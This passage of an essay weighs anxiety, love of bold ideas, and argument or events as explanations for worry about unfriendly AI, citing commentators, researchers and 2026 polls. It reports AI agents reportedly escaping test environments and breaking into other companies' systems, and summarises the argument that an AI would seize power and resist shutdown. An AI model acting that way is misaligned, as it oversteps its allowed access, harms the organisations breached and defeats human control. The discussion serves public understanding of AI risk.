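The calculation justifies acting on each warning while still giving it only a 2 per cent chance of being true. But believing every warning would have protected our ancestors just as well, because they would have acted on what they believed. If people inherited that habit, an anxious person may move from "we should take precautions" to "it is going to happen" without noticing.

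Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 5 per cent chance can therefore support precautions while expecting things to turn out fine, and a critic can't refute her by showing that the catastrophe probably won't happen. But she needs to know how much harm the precautions would do and whether they work. If a needless precaution does 20 units of harm and a missed danger does 80, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. With the original figures, a precaution that removes only a tenth of the damage is worth taking only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 9 per cent. A long halt to AI research could do a lot of harm through lost medicines and might not prevent much, so the smoke detector is a poor guide to whether to support one.

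Fear can also make people disregard probability, which legal scholars call probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people hardly care whether its chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. A person in this state might well give in to Pascal's mugger. But many people who worry about unfriendly AI don't think the chance is tiny, so anxiety would have to explain why their estimates are so high.

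### Strangers, descendants and misplaced minds

The psychologist Edward Clint gave an evolutionary explanation for fear of AI in *Irrational AI-nxiety* (Quillette, 2017). Before there were courts and states, he argues, unfamiliar people were a serious threat, so natural selection favoured wariness at any sign of them. Twenty sets of tracks should alarm us more than one set, and a sophisticated weapon more than a fishing pole. A powerful AI suggests an unfamiliar and very capable mind, so it sets off the same alarm.

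Clint compares the fear of unfriendly AI to the fear of aliens and ghosts. People imagine that aliens would cross the galaxy to conquer or abduct us, though intelligence doesn't require an interest in conquest. They also imagine that death turns ordinary people into vengeful ghosts. He thinks that in both cases we suspect the worst of a mind whose purposes we don't know. He points out that pandas are less fierce than other bears but no stupider, and he expects people to shape AI as they shaped dogs, by choosing the temperament they want.

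This explains a fear of hostile machines better than it explains Yudkowsky's worry, which does not require the machine to be hostile. Clint's reassurance also assumes that builders will get the temperament they choose, which worried people doubt. OpenAI presumably did not intend for its two models to escape a closed testing environment in 2026, as they reportedly did. Clint also underestimated the technology. He wrote that AI resembling bits of the nervous system could do almost nothing, but neural networks of that general kind now underlie the leading systems. He may be right about where the fear comes from, but he was too quick to assume that it had no basis.

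The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2023 that much of the fear of AI is really discomfort with a changed future. In four decades among futurists, he had found that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, and then they are appalled. They usually reassure themselves that it is only science fiction, but he thought ChatGPT had made that harder to believe.

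Hanson added that our descendants would alarm us even without AI. Cultures change greatly over time, at a pace that roughly follows technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within about a century. People alive today might then have to share the world with more powerful humans whose values they find repugnant. He thinks this prospect is similar to the one people fear from unfriendly AI, and says that people who fear machines much more than descendants can't explain why. One reader replied that he and his friends welcome new technology in general. Another replied that "all humans die" seems an important difference.

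Hanson's theory fits members of the public who first thought about the subject in 2023, but it fits the early worriers badly. Many of them were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, enhance the human mind and even upload their brains to computers, so it isn't obvious that they feared change.

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied both transhumanists and LessWrong through an "anthropology of anxiety". She looked for incidents of fear, the forms they took and the cultural stories behind them. When Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot leaping over obstacles in 2018, for example, people on Twitter responded with alarm and jokes about the *Terminator* films. Singler suggests that AI disturbs us because it is "mind out of place", a mind where we do not expect one. She adapted the phrase from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who linked taboos to "matter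 out of place".

Her most striking case is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong member posted in 2010. He argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the post, saying it had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. The incident shows that people on the site could feel intense fear about AI. But on Yudkowsky's account the argument caused the distress. To explain why people worry about AI, anxiety would have to lead them to accept such arguments.

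Singler also saw anxiety in the optimism at a transhumanist conference in Britain, where she thought the speakers' hopes reflected distress about present suffering. She may be right about the speakers, but if both hope and despair about AI come from anxiety, anxiety does not explain why some people hope and others despair.

### Fear as an escape from pain

Valentine, a LessWrong writer who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012 to teach reasoning skills, makes a more personal version of this case. He had spent about a decade trying to save the world, and later concluded that he had been using the fear of its end "like an addictive drug".

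In 2022 he offered other readers a way out of their anxiety. By his account, a person carries an old pain that feels unbearable and covers it up by thinking hard about the end of the world. The resulting alarm makes the thoughts seem urgent and true. The relief doesn't last, so the person thinks about AI again. He advised people to stop strategising for a moment and notice what their bodies felt. He also proposed a test: if your body is in a state of emergency, but your survival does not depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you are not seeing reality accurately.

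One commenter objected that a prisoner dying of thirst behind a combination lock might need more than a day to try every code. The danger would be real and the work urgent, even though no single minute would decide whether the prisoner escaped. Another replied that a pounding heart would not help the prisoner try the codes. That is a good defence of the advice to calm down, but the prisoner would still be right about the danger and the urgency.

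Valentine said he was describing what fuels people's fixation on AI, and allowed that their reasoning about its danger might be "perfectly correct". But he also claimed that wanting an answer about the real danger was itself a symptom of the addiction, which makes his account hard to challenge. A commenter complained that one could dismiss a Red Sox fan's devotion in the same way.

Some readers recognised themselves or their friends. One had spent his teens and twenties worrying about nuclear war and environmental collapse, long before he took AI seriously, and eventually decided that his worry came from fear of his own death. Another described two friends whose dread about the environment seemed to disguise an anxiety they already had. A third said the post described how he used to live and would have been excellent advice then, but he still thought AI might kill everyone.

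Other readers said their experience was nothing like this, yet they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. One said he would much rather build new things than prevent disasters, and was disappointed that reality did not match his preference. These are self-reports from readers who chose to comment, so they don't show how common either experience is. They do suggest that anxiety drives the worry of some people and not others. One commenter proposed listing a dozen signs and counting how many people showed them, which would have been more useful than further argument.

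### When fear makes people look away

Some frightened people study what frightens them, but others change the subject, put off the medical test or decide that the danger is nonsense. Hanson's science-fiction defence similarly lets people dismiss an uncomfortable future without examining it. One reader of the 2022 post stopped reading because it made her feel awful, and another had coped with a childhood terror of death by learning not to think about it. Anxiety could therefore produce sceptics as well as worriers, so it explains worry about unfriendly AI only if we can predict which it will produce.

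Valentine's description suggests one answer. He wrote that alarm leads either to frantic activity or to collapse, and that the fixation thrives when the problem seems barely solvable. On this view, an anxious person who thinks she can help, perhaps because she can program, will keep reading about AI, while one who feels helpless will avoid the subject or persuade herself that there is nothing to fear. This is plausible, but testing it would require measuring people's sense of control before they formed a view about AI. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could claim after the fact that every worrier had felt able to help and every sceptic had felt helpless.

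A count of anxious people on AI risk forums or at safety institutes would also miss those whose anxiety makes them avoid the subject. So even if an institute's staff turned out to be unusually anxious, anxiety might still lead more people to avoid the subject than to take an interest in it.

### Distinctive predictions

If anxiety causes the worry, the anxiety should usually appear before the person hears about unfriendly AI, and only studies that follow people for years can show whether it does. A generally anxious person should also give higher odds than others do to unrelated dangers, such as pandemics, plane crashes and her own illness. Neither a salary nor an argument about AI gives her a reason to do that. She should worry in private too, when there is nobody to impress and the worry keeps her awake.

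If Lerner and Keltner are right, people who are angry at AI companies should give lower odds of catastrophe than people who are afraid of AI, even if both groups want the companies stopped. The other explanations give no reason to expect this.

Anxious people should also respond differently when an argument fails. A person convinced by one particular route to catastrophe should worry less when that route is ruled out, while an anxious person may move to another. The essay *Varieties of doom* includes the complaint that people shift their anxiety from one feared outcome to the next, and that this is much of why discussion rarely changes their minds. A person could also move on for good reasons, since several other routes may remain. But her overall estimate of the risk should still fall a little. If it never falls, however many routes are ruled out, it probably does not come from the arguments.

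The clearest test would be to treat the anxiety. If anxiety makes people expect a catastrophe, therapy or medication should lower the probability they give to it, as well as their distress. The reader who calmed down and still thought AI might kill everyone is evidence against this, but he is only one case, and nobody recorded the odds he gave beforehand.

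## The case for enthusiasm about bold ideas

People can read about unfriendly AI out of interest, without any dread. The LessWrong commenter who suggested "ooh, shiny! cool idea!" as a motive had such people in mind. The idea plausibly attracts people who enjoy ideas, but it is harder to show that enjoying it leads them to believe it.

### From interest to belief

Suppose a mathematics student hears that a superintelligent machine built to make paper clips might kill everyone for the raw materials. She doesn't believe it, but she thinks about it and tells two friends. She keeps hearing the claim over the next few months, and it stops sounding strange. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have encountered it before.

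She also starts filling in the story, working out how the machine might get money, why nobody would switch it off, and what is wrong with the obvious objections. A detailed story feels more likely than a vague one because it is easier to imagine, but each added detail is another thing that could be false. Two years later she knows more about the subject than anyone she meets, and people ask for her expert opinion.

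Her classmates who found the idea dull never learned enough to argue with her. A person who thinks unfriendly AI is boring nonsense will rarely spend years refuting it, so most of the experts will be people who like the subject, even if enjoying it has no effect on anyone's judgement.

### What makes a claim interesting

The sociologist Murray Davis (1971), in *That's Interesting!*, argued that theorists become famous because their theories are interesting, and that truth has very little to do with it. He examined social theories in wide circulation and found that each one denied something its audience took for granted. They all fit the form "What seems to be X is in reality non-X". Émile Durkheim, for example, treated suicide, which people considered an individual act, as a process characteristic of a society. Davis sorted these denials into twelve logical types. He added that an audience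 also wants a practical consequence, and will answer "So what?" to a theory that gives it no reason to change what it is doing.

The argument about unfriendly AI is a good example of a bold idea. According to the argument, a machine could destroy us without hating us, and a far more intelligent being wouldn't necessarily be kinder. Most people assume that at least one of these claims is false. The argument also has a large practical consequence, since a programmer who accepts it may feel she should change jobs.

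Davis studied only theories that had succeeded, and did not count the many forgotten theories that must also have contradicted common assumptions. His own article contradicts one too. It opens with the old belief that theorists are great because their theories are true, and immediately declares this false.

Sacha Altay, Emma de Araujo and Hugo Mercier tested a related idea in three experiments with 904 people. They showed participants true and fake news stories and asked how accurate each one was, how interesting it would be if it were true, and how likely they would be to share it. The second question measures "interestingness if true", or how much a claim would matter or amaze if it were true, regardless of its probability. People were more willing to share stories they thought were accurate, and also stories they thought would be interesting if true. They rated the fake stories as less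 accurate than the true ones but more interesting if true. Overall, they were still more likely to share the true ones.

An invented example shows how a bold claim could nevertheless win. Give each claim a plausibility between 0 and 1 and a score for interest, then multiply them:

bold claim: 0.1 × 20 = 2

dull claim: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The bold claim scores higher even though it is one-ninth as plausible, and it continues to do so until its plausibility falls below 0.045. The experiments do not show that people multiply these quantities. But if attention works even roughly like this, it has the same weakness as Pascal's reasoning about the mugger, because a storyteller can make a claim more exciting faster than its plausibility falls.

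Sharing a story is different from believing it, however. The participants found the fake stories more interesting but still thought them less accurate, so interest did not immediately produce belief. If enthusiasm does cause belief, it would have to do so more slowly, through familiarity and elaboration, which these experiments did not test.

Holistic News' *Fake News Only Scare Us. Truth Still Wins Online* reports four experiments by Australian researchers in which people found truthful messages more interesting than false ones. But the researchers wrote those messages themselves, whereas the fake news people see online has presumably spread because somebody found it exciting. A reader may also find a story dull because she thinks it is false, so it helps to ask how interesting it would be if true.

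Most people avoid sharing fake news, partly because it would damage their reputation. In four experiments with 3,656 participants, Altay, Hacquin and Mercier (*Why do so few people share fake news?*, 2020) found that people lose trust in someone who shares it, even when the story suits their politics, and that the trust is difficult to win back. This deters people only if the audience can find out that the story is false. Someone who forecast an AI catastrophe in 2012 risked ridicule, but nobody could prove the forecast wrong.

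### Saving the world from an armchair

In 2012 a LessWrong member called aaronsw raised this suspicion about the site itself. He was almost certainly Aaron Swartz, the programmer and activist, whose website had the same name. A friend had asked him whether it was a coincidence that so many people on LessWrong cared about making AI friendly, and whether they would all be working on asteroids if Yudkowsky had been obsessed with those instead.

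Swartz suspected that AI had a special attraction because people could try to save the planet from it "without getting out of bed", whereas stopping an asteroid requires building things, testing them and solving a lot of tedious engineering problems. The Singularity Institute even held that nobody should start building an AI until someone had solved all the theoretical problems. Swartz said this proved nothing, but he found it "awfully suspicious" that people who love thinking about ideas had persuaded themselves that they could save the species by doing so.

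Some readers replied that the work was extremely hard. One of them challenged the critics to explain how an AI could prove that a change to its own program was safe, given Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. This is a good answer to a charge of laziness, but a person who loves ideas would choose to work on a hard problem in logic.

The reply about asteroids was better. Impacts large enough to cause a mass extinction are very rare, so a person has a good reason to worry more about AI, whether or not she likes staying in bed. Swartz needed to compare AI with a danger that seemed about as likely but required laboratories and fieldwork, such as an engineered pandemic. If LessWrong members had neglected that danger without explanation, his suspicion would have been much harder to dismiss.

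Readers also disagreed about how the site's members had come to care about AI. One guessed that the concern began with Yudkowsky, who had the highest status there, and spread because others wanted to belong to an admired group. Another said he wouldn't have listened to Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky hadn't been talking about AI. If most members were like the second reader, Yudkowsky would have attracted different people had he been obsessed with asteroids instead.

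The institute's critics liked bold ideas too. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* lists what they wanted instead of a team to build friendly AI. Some of their suggestions were modest, such as better computer security or better laws, but they also suggested copying human minds into computers and using technology to make people more intelligent. A taste for bold ideas therefore cannot explain why these critics disagreed with the institute, though it may explain why they all cared enough to argue.

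### The danger of being clever

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made an entertaining case for this explanation in a conference talk in Zagreb, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". In the published text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it is fun to think about and, with the technology of the time, impossible to test by experiment. A clever person can reason from first principles to a preposterous conclusion and feel confident in it, because no experiment can show that she is wrong.

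Cegłowski thinks other enthusiasts make this worse. He says they give more credibility to whoever has the most outlandish ideas, because it takes courage to follow an argument to the end. In most circles, a person would lose some respect for holding a strange belief.

He recommends looking at such beliefs from outside. In his example, visitors in funny robes come to your door and make an ironclad case that a UFO will arrive in two years. You will join them if you judge only their arguments, but if you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, you will conclude that they belong to a cult, even though you can't find the flaw in their case.

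The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute was by then known, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem", and recommended stating ideas precisely enough that other people can point to any mistake. On the rewards for craziness, MIRI replied that wilder ideas may win headlines but do not seem to attract more researchers or money. For example, it said researchers engaged more with Bostrom than with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who, according to Cegłowski, believes he will never die. But Bostrom wrote the book that Cegłowski was mocking, so the comparison suggests that researchers prefer bold ideas with careful arguments, which is consistent with a love of bold ideas.

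Both Swartz and Cegłowski were describing a subject that people could only think about. In June 2026, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* revived Cegłowski's talk and quoted its line about string theory, but left out his qualification "given our current technology". That qualification matters because researchers at AI companies now test systems that sometimes behave in ways nobody intended, such as the two OpenAI models that reportedly escaped. Although these tests cannot show what a superintelligence would do, they mean that someone can work on the problem all day without building what Cegłowski called a "crystal palace" of pure thought.

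Cegłowski's thesis also fits Davis's description. He argued that intelligence makes people more vulnerable to foolish beliefs, whereas people usually assume it protects them. That idea is at least as much fun as the one he was attacking, which may be partly why people still share his talk.

### Dangers that are hard to analyse

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He quotes Toby Ord, who ranks these risks in *The Precipice*, as admitting that the case for AI risk is the most speculative of the major ones. Garfinkel's explanation for this pattern doesn't require anyone to enjoy speculation, though the pattern itself seems to support Swartz.

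When people first hear of a possible threat to humanity, he says, they might reasonably give it about a 10 per cent chance of ending badly by default. If they could then study it thoroughly, they would become less worried in about nine cases out of ten. Researchers who could settle every question about ten such threats would expect to dismiss nine and confirm one. If they could study only nine, their estimates for most of those would fall close to zero, while the tenth would stay at 10 per cent and so rank near the top.

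Scientists can study the dangers of climate change using tested models and records of past temperature changes. For misaligned AI, Garfinkel says, researchers must rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments, the behaviour of present systems that may be very unlike future ones, and the single example of human evolution. He adds that worrying more about AI than about other risks can still be rational. Someone may expect clearer thinking to reassure her but be unable to rule out that it would alarm her much more.

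An outsider who sees clever people worrying about the most speculative danger can't tell whether they enjoy speculation or have no way to settle the question. Enthusiasm might still affect the probability a person starts with. Garfinkel says some people seem to start near 50 per cent and want evidence to bring them down, while he starts low and needs arguments to bring him up. The available evidence can't change either estimate much, so if fondness for the idea raised someone's first guess, her final estimate would still be higher because of it.

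### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky was excited about superintelligence for years before he worried about it. He described the change in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008. In the discussion of the first, *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he confirmed that intelligence had been a "terminal value" for him in 1995, something he valued for its own sake. He filed the post under "affective death spiral", his term for a loop in which liking an idea makes a person see more good in it, which makes them like it more.

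At that time Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligent machine would also be supremely moral. One reader mocked this belief by imagining a cow thinking the same of humans as a bolt entered its brain. People are far more intelligent than cows, yet they eat them. Yudkowsky replied that comments like this had led his younger self to associate criticism of the idea with bad analogies. His enthusiasm survived partly because the objections he met seemed too poor to take seriously.

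Some of his readers valued intelligence almost as much. One said he wouldn't trade a single IQ point for all the silver spoons in the world, though another would gladly have given one up for ten million dollars. People who value intelligence so highly may overestimate what it can achieve, and the argument about unfriendly AI depends on intelligence being able to achieve a great deal. Cegłowski objected that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not talk a cat into a carrier. MIRI answered that an AI could hire someone to do it.

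In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to speed up the arrival of superintelligent AI. Over the next few years he concluded that such a machine would not be moral unless someone worked out how to make it so, and that his original plan could have been disastrous. *Yudkowsky’s Coming of Age* lists his posts about this change of mind in order, from *Raised in Technophilia* through *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

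Enthusiasm explains well why he took up the subject and why he was an optimist at first. It explains much less well why he became worried, since he had to give up his favorite belief and his institute's founding purpose. He also resisted the new idea as he gave ground, which he wouldn't have needed to do if, as a cynic might say, he was just exchanging one thrilling idea for another that gave him a more heroic part. The only evidence is his own memory, and he wrote the series to illustrate how irrational beliefs work, so he may have made his younger self seem more foolish, and his conversion neater, than they were.

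### Why not a happier idea?

Yudkowsky's early optimism points to a problem with the whole explanation. A machine that cures every disease is as new and astonishing as one that kills everybody, so people who love astonishing ideas should be as ready to believe in the first as in the second.

Many people who believe in superintelligence are hopeful about it. Cegłowski counted four ways believers expect it to make them immortal. It might keep their bodies young, copy their brains into a computer, or reconstruct them after death from other people's memories. If our world is already a simulation, whoever runs it might restore them from a backup. The hopeful and the fearful agree that a superintelligence is possible and would be immensely powerful. Enthusiasm could persuade someone of this without settling whether the result would be good or bad.

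Davis's theory that ideas are interesting when they contradict what listeners assume may explain why some audiences prefer the pessimistic version. Transhumanists around 2000 assumed that technology would save them, so the claim that it might kill them was more surprising than another promise of long life. By the same reasoning, a group that has come to expect catastrophe should find it more exciting to hear that AI is safe. This prediction is useful only if someone establishes what the group assumes before seeing which idea it likes.

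People also enjoy frightening things. The psychologist Coltan Scrivner studies morbid curiosity, an interest in learning about dangerous or threatening things. His questionnaire covers the minds of dangerous people, violence, bodily injuries and paranormal threats. In early 2020, as Covid-19 spread, many people watched *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly pandemic. A real danger can make people want more stories about it.

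Cegłowski may have felt this in his twenties, when he used to drive home at night through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio programme on which conspiracy theorists and other fringe thinkers discussed their ideas. He would arrive home terrified, or pull over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He says that AI scenarios give him the same feeling. He does not say that he enjoyed being frightened, but he kept listening to the programme.

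If many people who worry about AI resemble him, anxiety and enthusiasm overlap as explanations, because one article can both frighten and delight a reader. But people usually need to feel safe to enjoy fear. Someone who watches a horror film knows that the murderer can't leave the screen, and someone who read about superintelligence in 2005 could suppose that it was many decades away. A researcher who expects to die of it before the end of the decade can't feel safe in this way. Morbid curiosity therefore explains why people first read about unfriendly AI better than it explains why Coxon gave up his shares.

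### What should happen when the idea grows dull

If enthusiasm causes the worry, we would expect people to worry most about the most interesting dangers. Suppose someone thinks two disasters are equally likely and equally deadly, one caused by an AI that secretly builds microscopic weapons and the other by a chain of faulty updates to hospital software. We would expect an enthusiast to keep thinking about the weapons and forget the software, and an anxious person to worry about both.

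Someone who worries about AI because she loves bold ideas should also be drawn to strange ideas that threaten nobody. Cegłowski complained that people who accept AI risk also adopt other odd beliefs, including brain scanning, the colonisation of the galaxy and the theory that we live in a simulation. MIRI answered that beliefs often cluster because similar principles support them, and described the simulation theory as "deeply questionable". Strange ideas with no logical connection to AI would therefore be the best test. If worried people are unusually fond of those as well, a general taste for strangeness is probably involved, and it should show up in measures of openness to experience.

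Enthusiasts might also keep discussing superintelligence after deciding that it is remote. A safety researcher replied to *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a sceptical post by the computer scientist Cal Newport. He agreed that today's language models will not lead to superintelligence and that it will not arrive in the next five years, but he still works on the subject. He may simply find it fascinating, but MIRI had given another reason in 2017, when it argued that the hardest problems need the earliest start.

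Novelty also wears off. MIRI hoped in the same reply that within ten years work on AI safety would "just feel like normal research". Nearly ten years later, hundreds of employees of AI companies sign open letters about the danger, and the idea is no longer confined to a few people on an obscure website. Those who came for the thrill should by now be moving on to something stranger. Yudkowsky has not, but his career and reputation also give him reasons to stay. It would be more informative to trace the ordinary members who joined the discussion around 2010 and wrote about it only as a hobby.

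The claim that enjoyment produces belief would not be hard to test. Researchers could give two groups the same argument for an AI catastrophe, once as a puzzle with a surprising solution and once as a dull memo that states the solution in its first line. Both groups would estimate the probability of catastrophe right after reading and again several months later. If enthusiasm works through familiarity and elaboration, the two groups' estimates should start close together. The puzzle readers should then think about the argument more often, and their estimates should slowly rise above the memo readers'.

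## The case that argument and events are enough

The puzzle and the memo would contain the same argument, and some readers might find it convincing even if the writing were dull. On this view, most people who worry about unfriendly AI changed their minds because they heard reasons to worry or saw something happen, though the reasons may still be bad.

The argument is roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build machines far more intelligent than people, and may succeed within years or decades. Nobody yet knows how to make sure such a machine has the goals its builders intend. Whatever its goals, more control over its surroundings would help it achieve them, so it would have a reason to gain power and to stop anyone from switching it off. Because people would be much less intelligent than the machine, they probably could not take that power back.

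The argument is old. According to the New Statesman, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. A seventy-year-old argument can't by itself explain why two of the world's best-known AI researchers became worried in 2023.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's leading AI systems. Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than anything he was building. He also said he had "kind of ignored" the threat to humanity. Then PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny, which shocked him.

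Hinton had also noticed an advantage computers have over brains. When one copy of a digital model learns something, every other copy can have it immediately, whereas a physicist must spend years teaching someone quantum mechanics. He concluded that digital intelligence might be better than ours. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said in an interview quoted in Hamilton's (2023) *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*. He gives the familiar argument about control in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, so the new part was his opinion of the machines.

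Money and status do little to explain this. Hinton had sold his company to Google for $44 million in 2012 and already had a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He also told Lazarus that he had no real regrets about his work, so he doesn't fit Andreessen's description of scientists who confess guilt to claim credit.

Hinton's reasoning was not always good, though. When Lazarus pressed him for a probability, he said that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50 per cent, but admitted that this was sloppy. The rule's answer depends on how the future is divided, since someone who considers three outcomes (AI kills everyone, some people or nobody) should give each of them a third.

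Bengio had read the argument in detail four years earlier, when he reviewed a draft of *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of superhuman AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, he recalled that he had understood Russell's reasoning but had not taken in what it meant for his own career. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

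When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 followed in March and was better at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. He suspected that its makers had needed no new principle, only more computing power and better training. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

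An argument and an event can work together, as they did for Bengio. Russell had explained what might happen if superhuman AI arrived, and because of ChatGPT, Bengio came to believe it might arrive while his grandson was young.

Bengio nevertheless thinks a motive delayed his change of mind. He writes that people want to believe they are good and their work is useful, so they brush aside the thought that it could be greatly destructive. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes him as saying in an interview, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". Even after changing his mind, he wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry.

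If Bengio is right about himself, the evidence changed his mind even though complacency suited his interests. But converts often describe their change of mind this way, because a belief sounds better founded if the believer resisted it. The accounts also differ slightly, since TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", while in his own essay he starts by checking its mistakes. He does not claim to have been free of emotion, and he suspects that biases still affect his thinking. He finds it hard to understand why many of his colleagues saw the same systems and stayed calm.

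### After the break-ins of 2026

If events persuade people, concern should rise after alarming ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations' systems during badly configured tests dating back to April.

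Polls since then have found plenty of concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a Politico survey two weeks earlier, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). But we can't tell from these figures whether the break-ins changed anyone's mind without answers to the same questions from before July.

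Where pollsters repeated a question, the answers changed only slightly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but with 1,277 respondents, a rise that small could be chance. Worry was also common before the break-ins. In June, 73 per cent of Americans were worried about increased use of AI, up from 68 per cent in 2023, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*.

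Attitudes toward AI don't simply depend on how capable it is, either. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that attitudes improved for two years, while AI models were becoming much more capable, and worsened only in 2026.

The largest change was among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same events, so events alone can't explain why only one of them became more worried. They may have read different accounts of those events or taken their lead from different politicians. President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, while Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

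News of the Hugging Face break-in was both evidence about how AI agents behave and a frightening story, so persuasion and fear would have raised concern at the same time. Even a sharp rise in concern the following week would not have shown that people had reasoned their way to it. In September, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace added warnings from insiders, which could have raised concern among people who had never heard of Hugging Face.

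The subject of people's worry would show more than its timing about whether it came from reasoning or fear. Someone who reasoned from the break-ins should worry more about AI agents but no more than before about AI taking jobs, whereas fear would probably make people worry more about both. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents doing harm on their own. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans and 33 per cent about AI agents, so much of the concern in these polls is not about unfriendly AI. If pollsters ask this again after the next incident, they can see whether the share more concerned about AI agents rises.

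An event that informs people without frightening them would also help to separate the two explanations. PaLM's explanation of a joke to Hinton is a good example. He learned something about the machine's intelligence from it, and few people would lose sleep over it unless they had already drawn a conclusion from it. By the time he spoke to Lazarus, he had been unable to sleep for months.

### How sincere people can go wrong together

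People can follow arguments honestly and calmly and still reach a badly mistaken estimate. Suppose there are twenty equally strong arguments about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, ten on each side. Each one moves a listener's odds of catastrophe up or down accordingly by a factor of 1.5, so someone who hears all twenty ends up where she began.

But few people spend years refuting an idea they think is nonsense, so suppose that researchers have found all ten arguments for the danger and only four against. A newcomer who starts at 5 per cent and hears all fourteen gets:

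odds = (5 ÷ 95) × 1.5⁶ ≈ 0.6, or a probability of about 37 per cent

She weighed every argument correctly but mistakenly treated them as a fair sample, when nobody had looked very hard for the other six. The arguments people find may also overlap, in which case she has counted the same reason several times.

Her friends can mislead her in a similar way. If nine of them put the risk at 20 per cent, she may think she has nine independent opinions, though eight may have taken the figure from the ninth. People who disagree also tend to leave. If half the members of a reading group find the argument weak, most of those members will stop coming, and next year's newcomers will mostly meet people who agree with it. AI companies can become complacent in the same way if frightened employees resign.

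A book event at Harvard in March 2026 gives some idea of how quickly newcomers respond to an argument. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens us with extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

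| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers raised their answers most, as we would expect if the argument was new to them. They also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot after an hour. Some may have raised their answers to please the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

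The people who had already heard a great deal about the argument did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, although they should have if hearing it has a lasting effect. Perhaps they had since come across good objections, or the effect wears off. Or the newcomers who chose to attend may have been alarmed already, since the book was called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the audience's average estimate was 50.5 per cent before Soares spoke.

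### Eight weeks with the other side

If hearing only one side were the main problem, people who spent weeks with their opponents should move towards their views. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate together what divides them. It asked 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants to read, argue online and by video, and forecast for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were subject experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the effective altruism movement.

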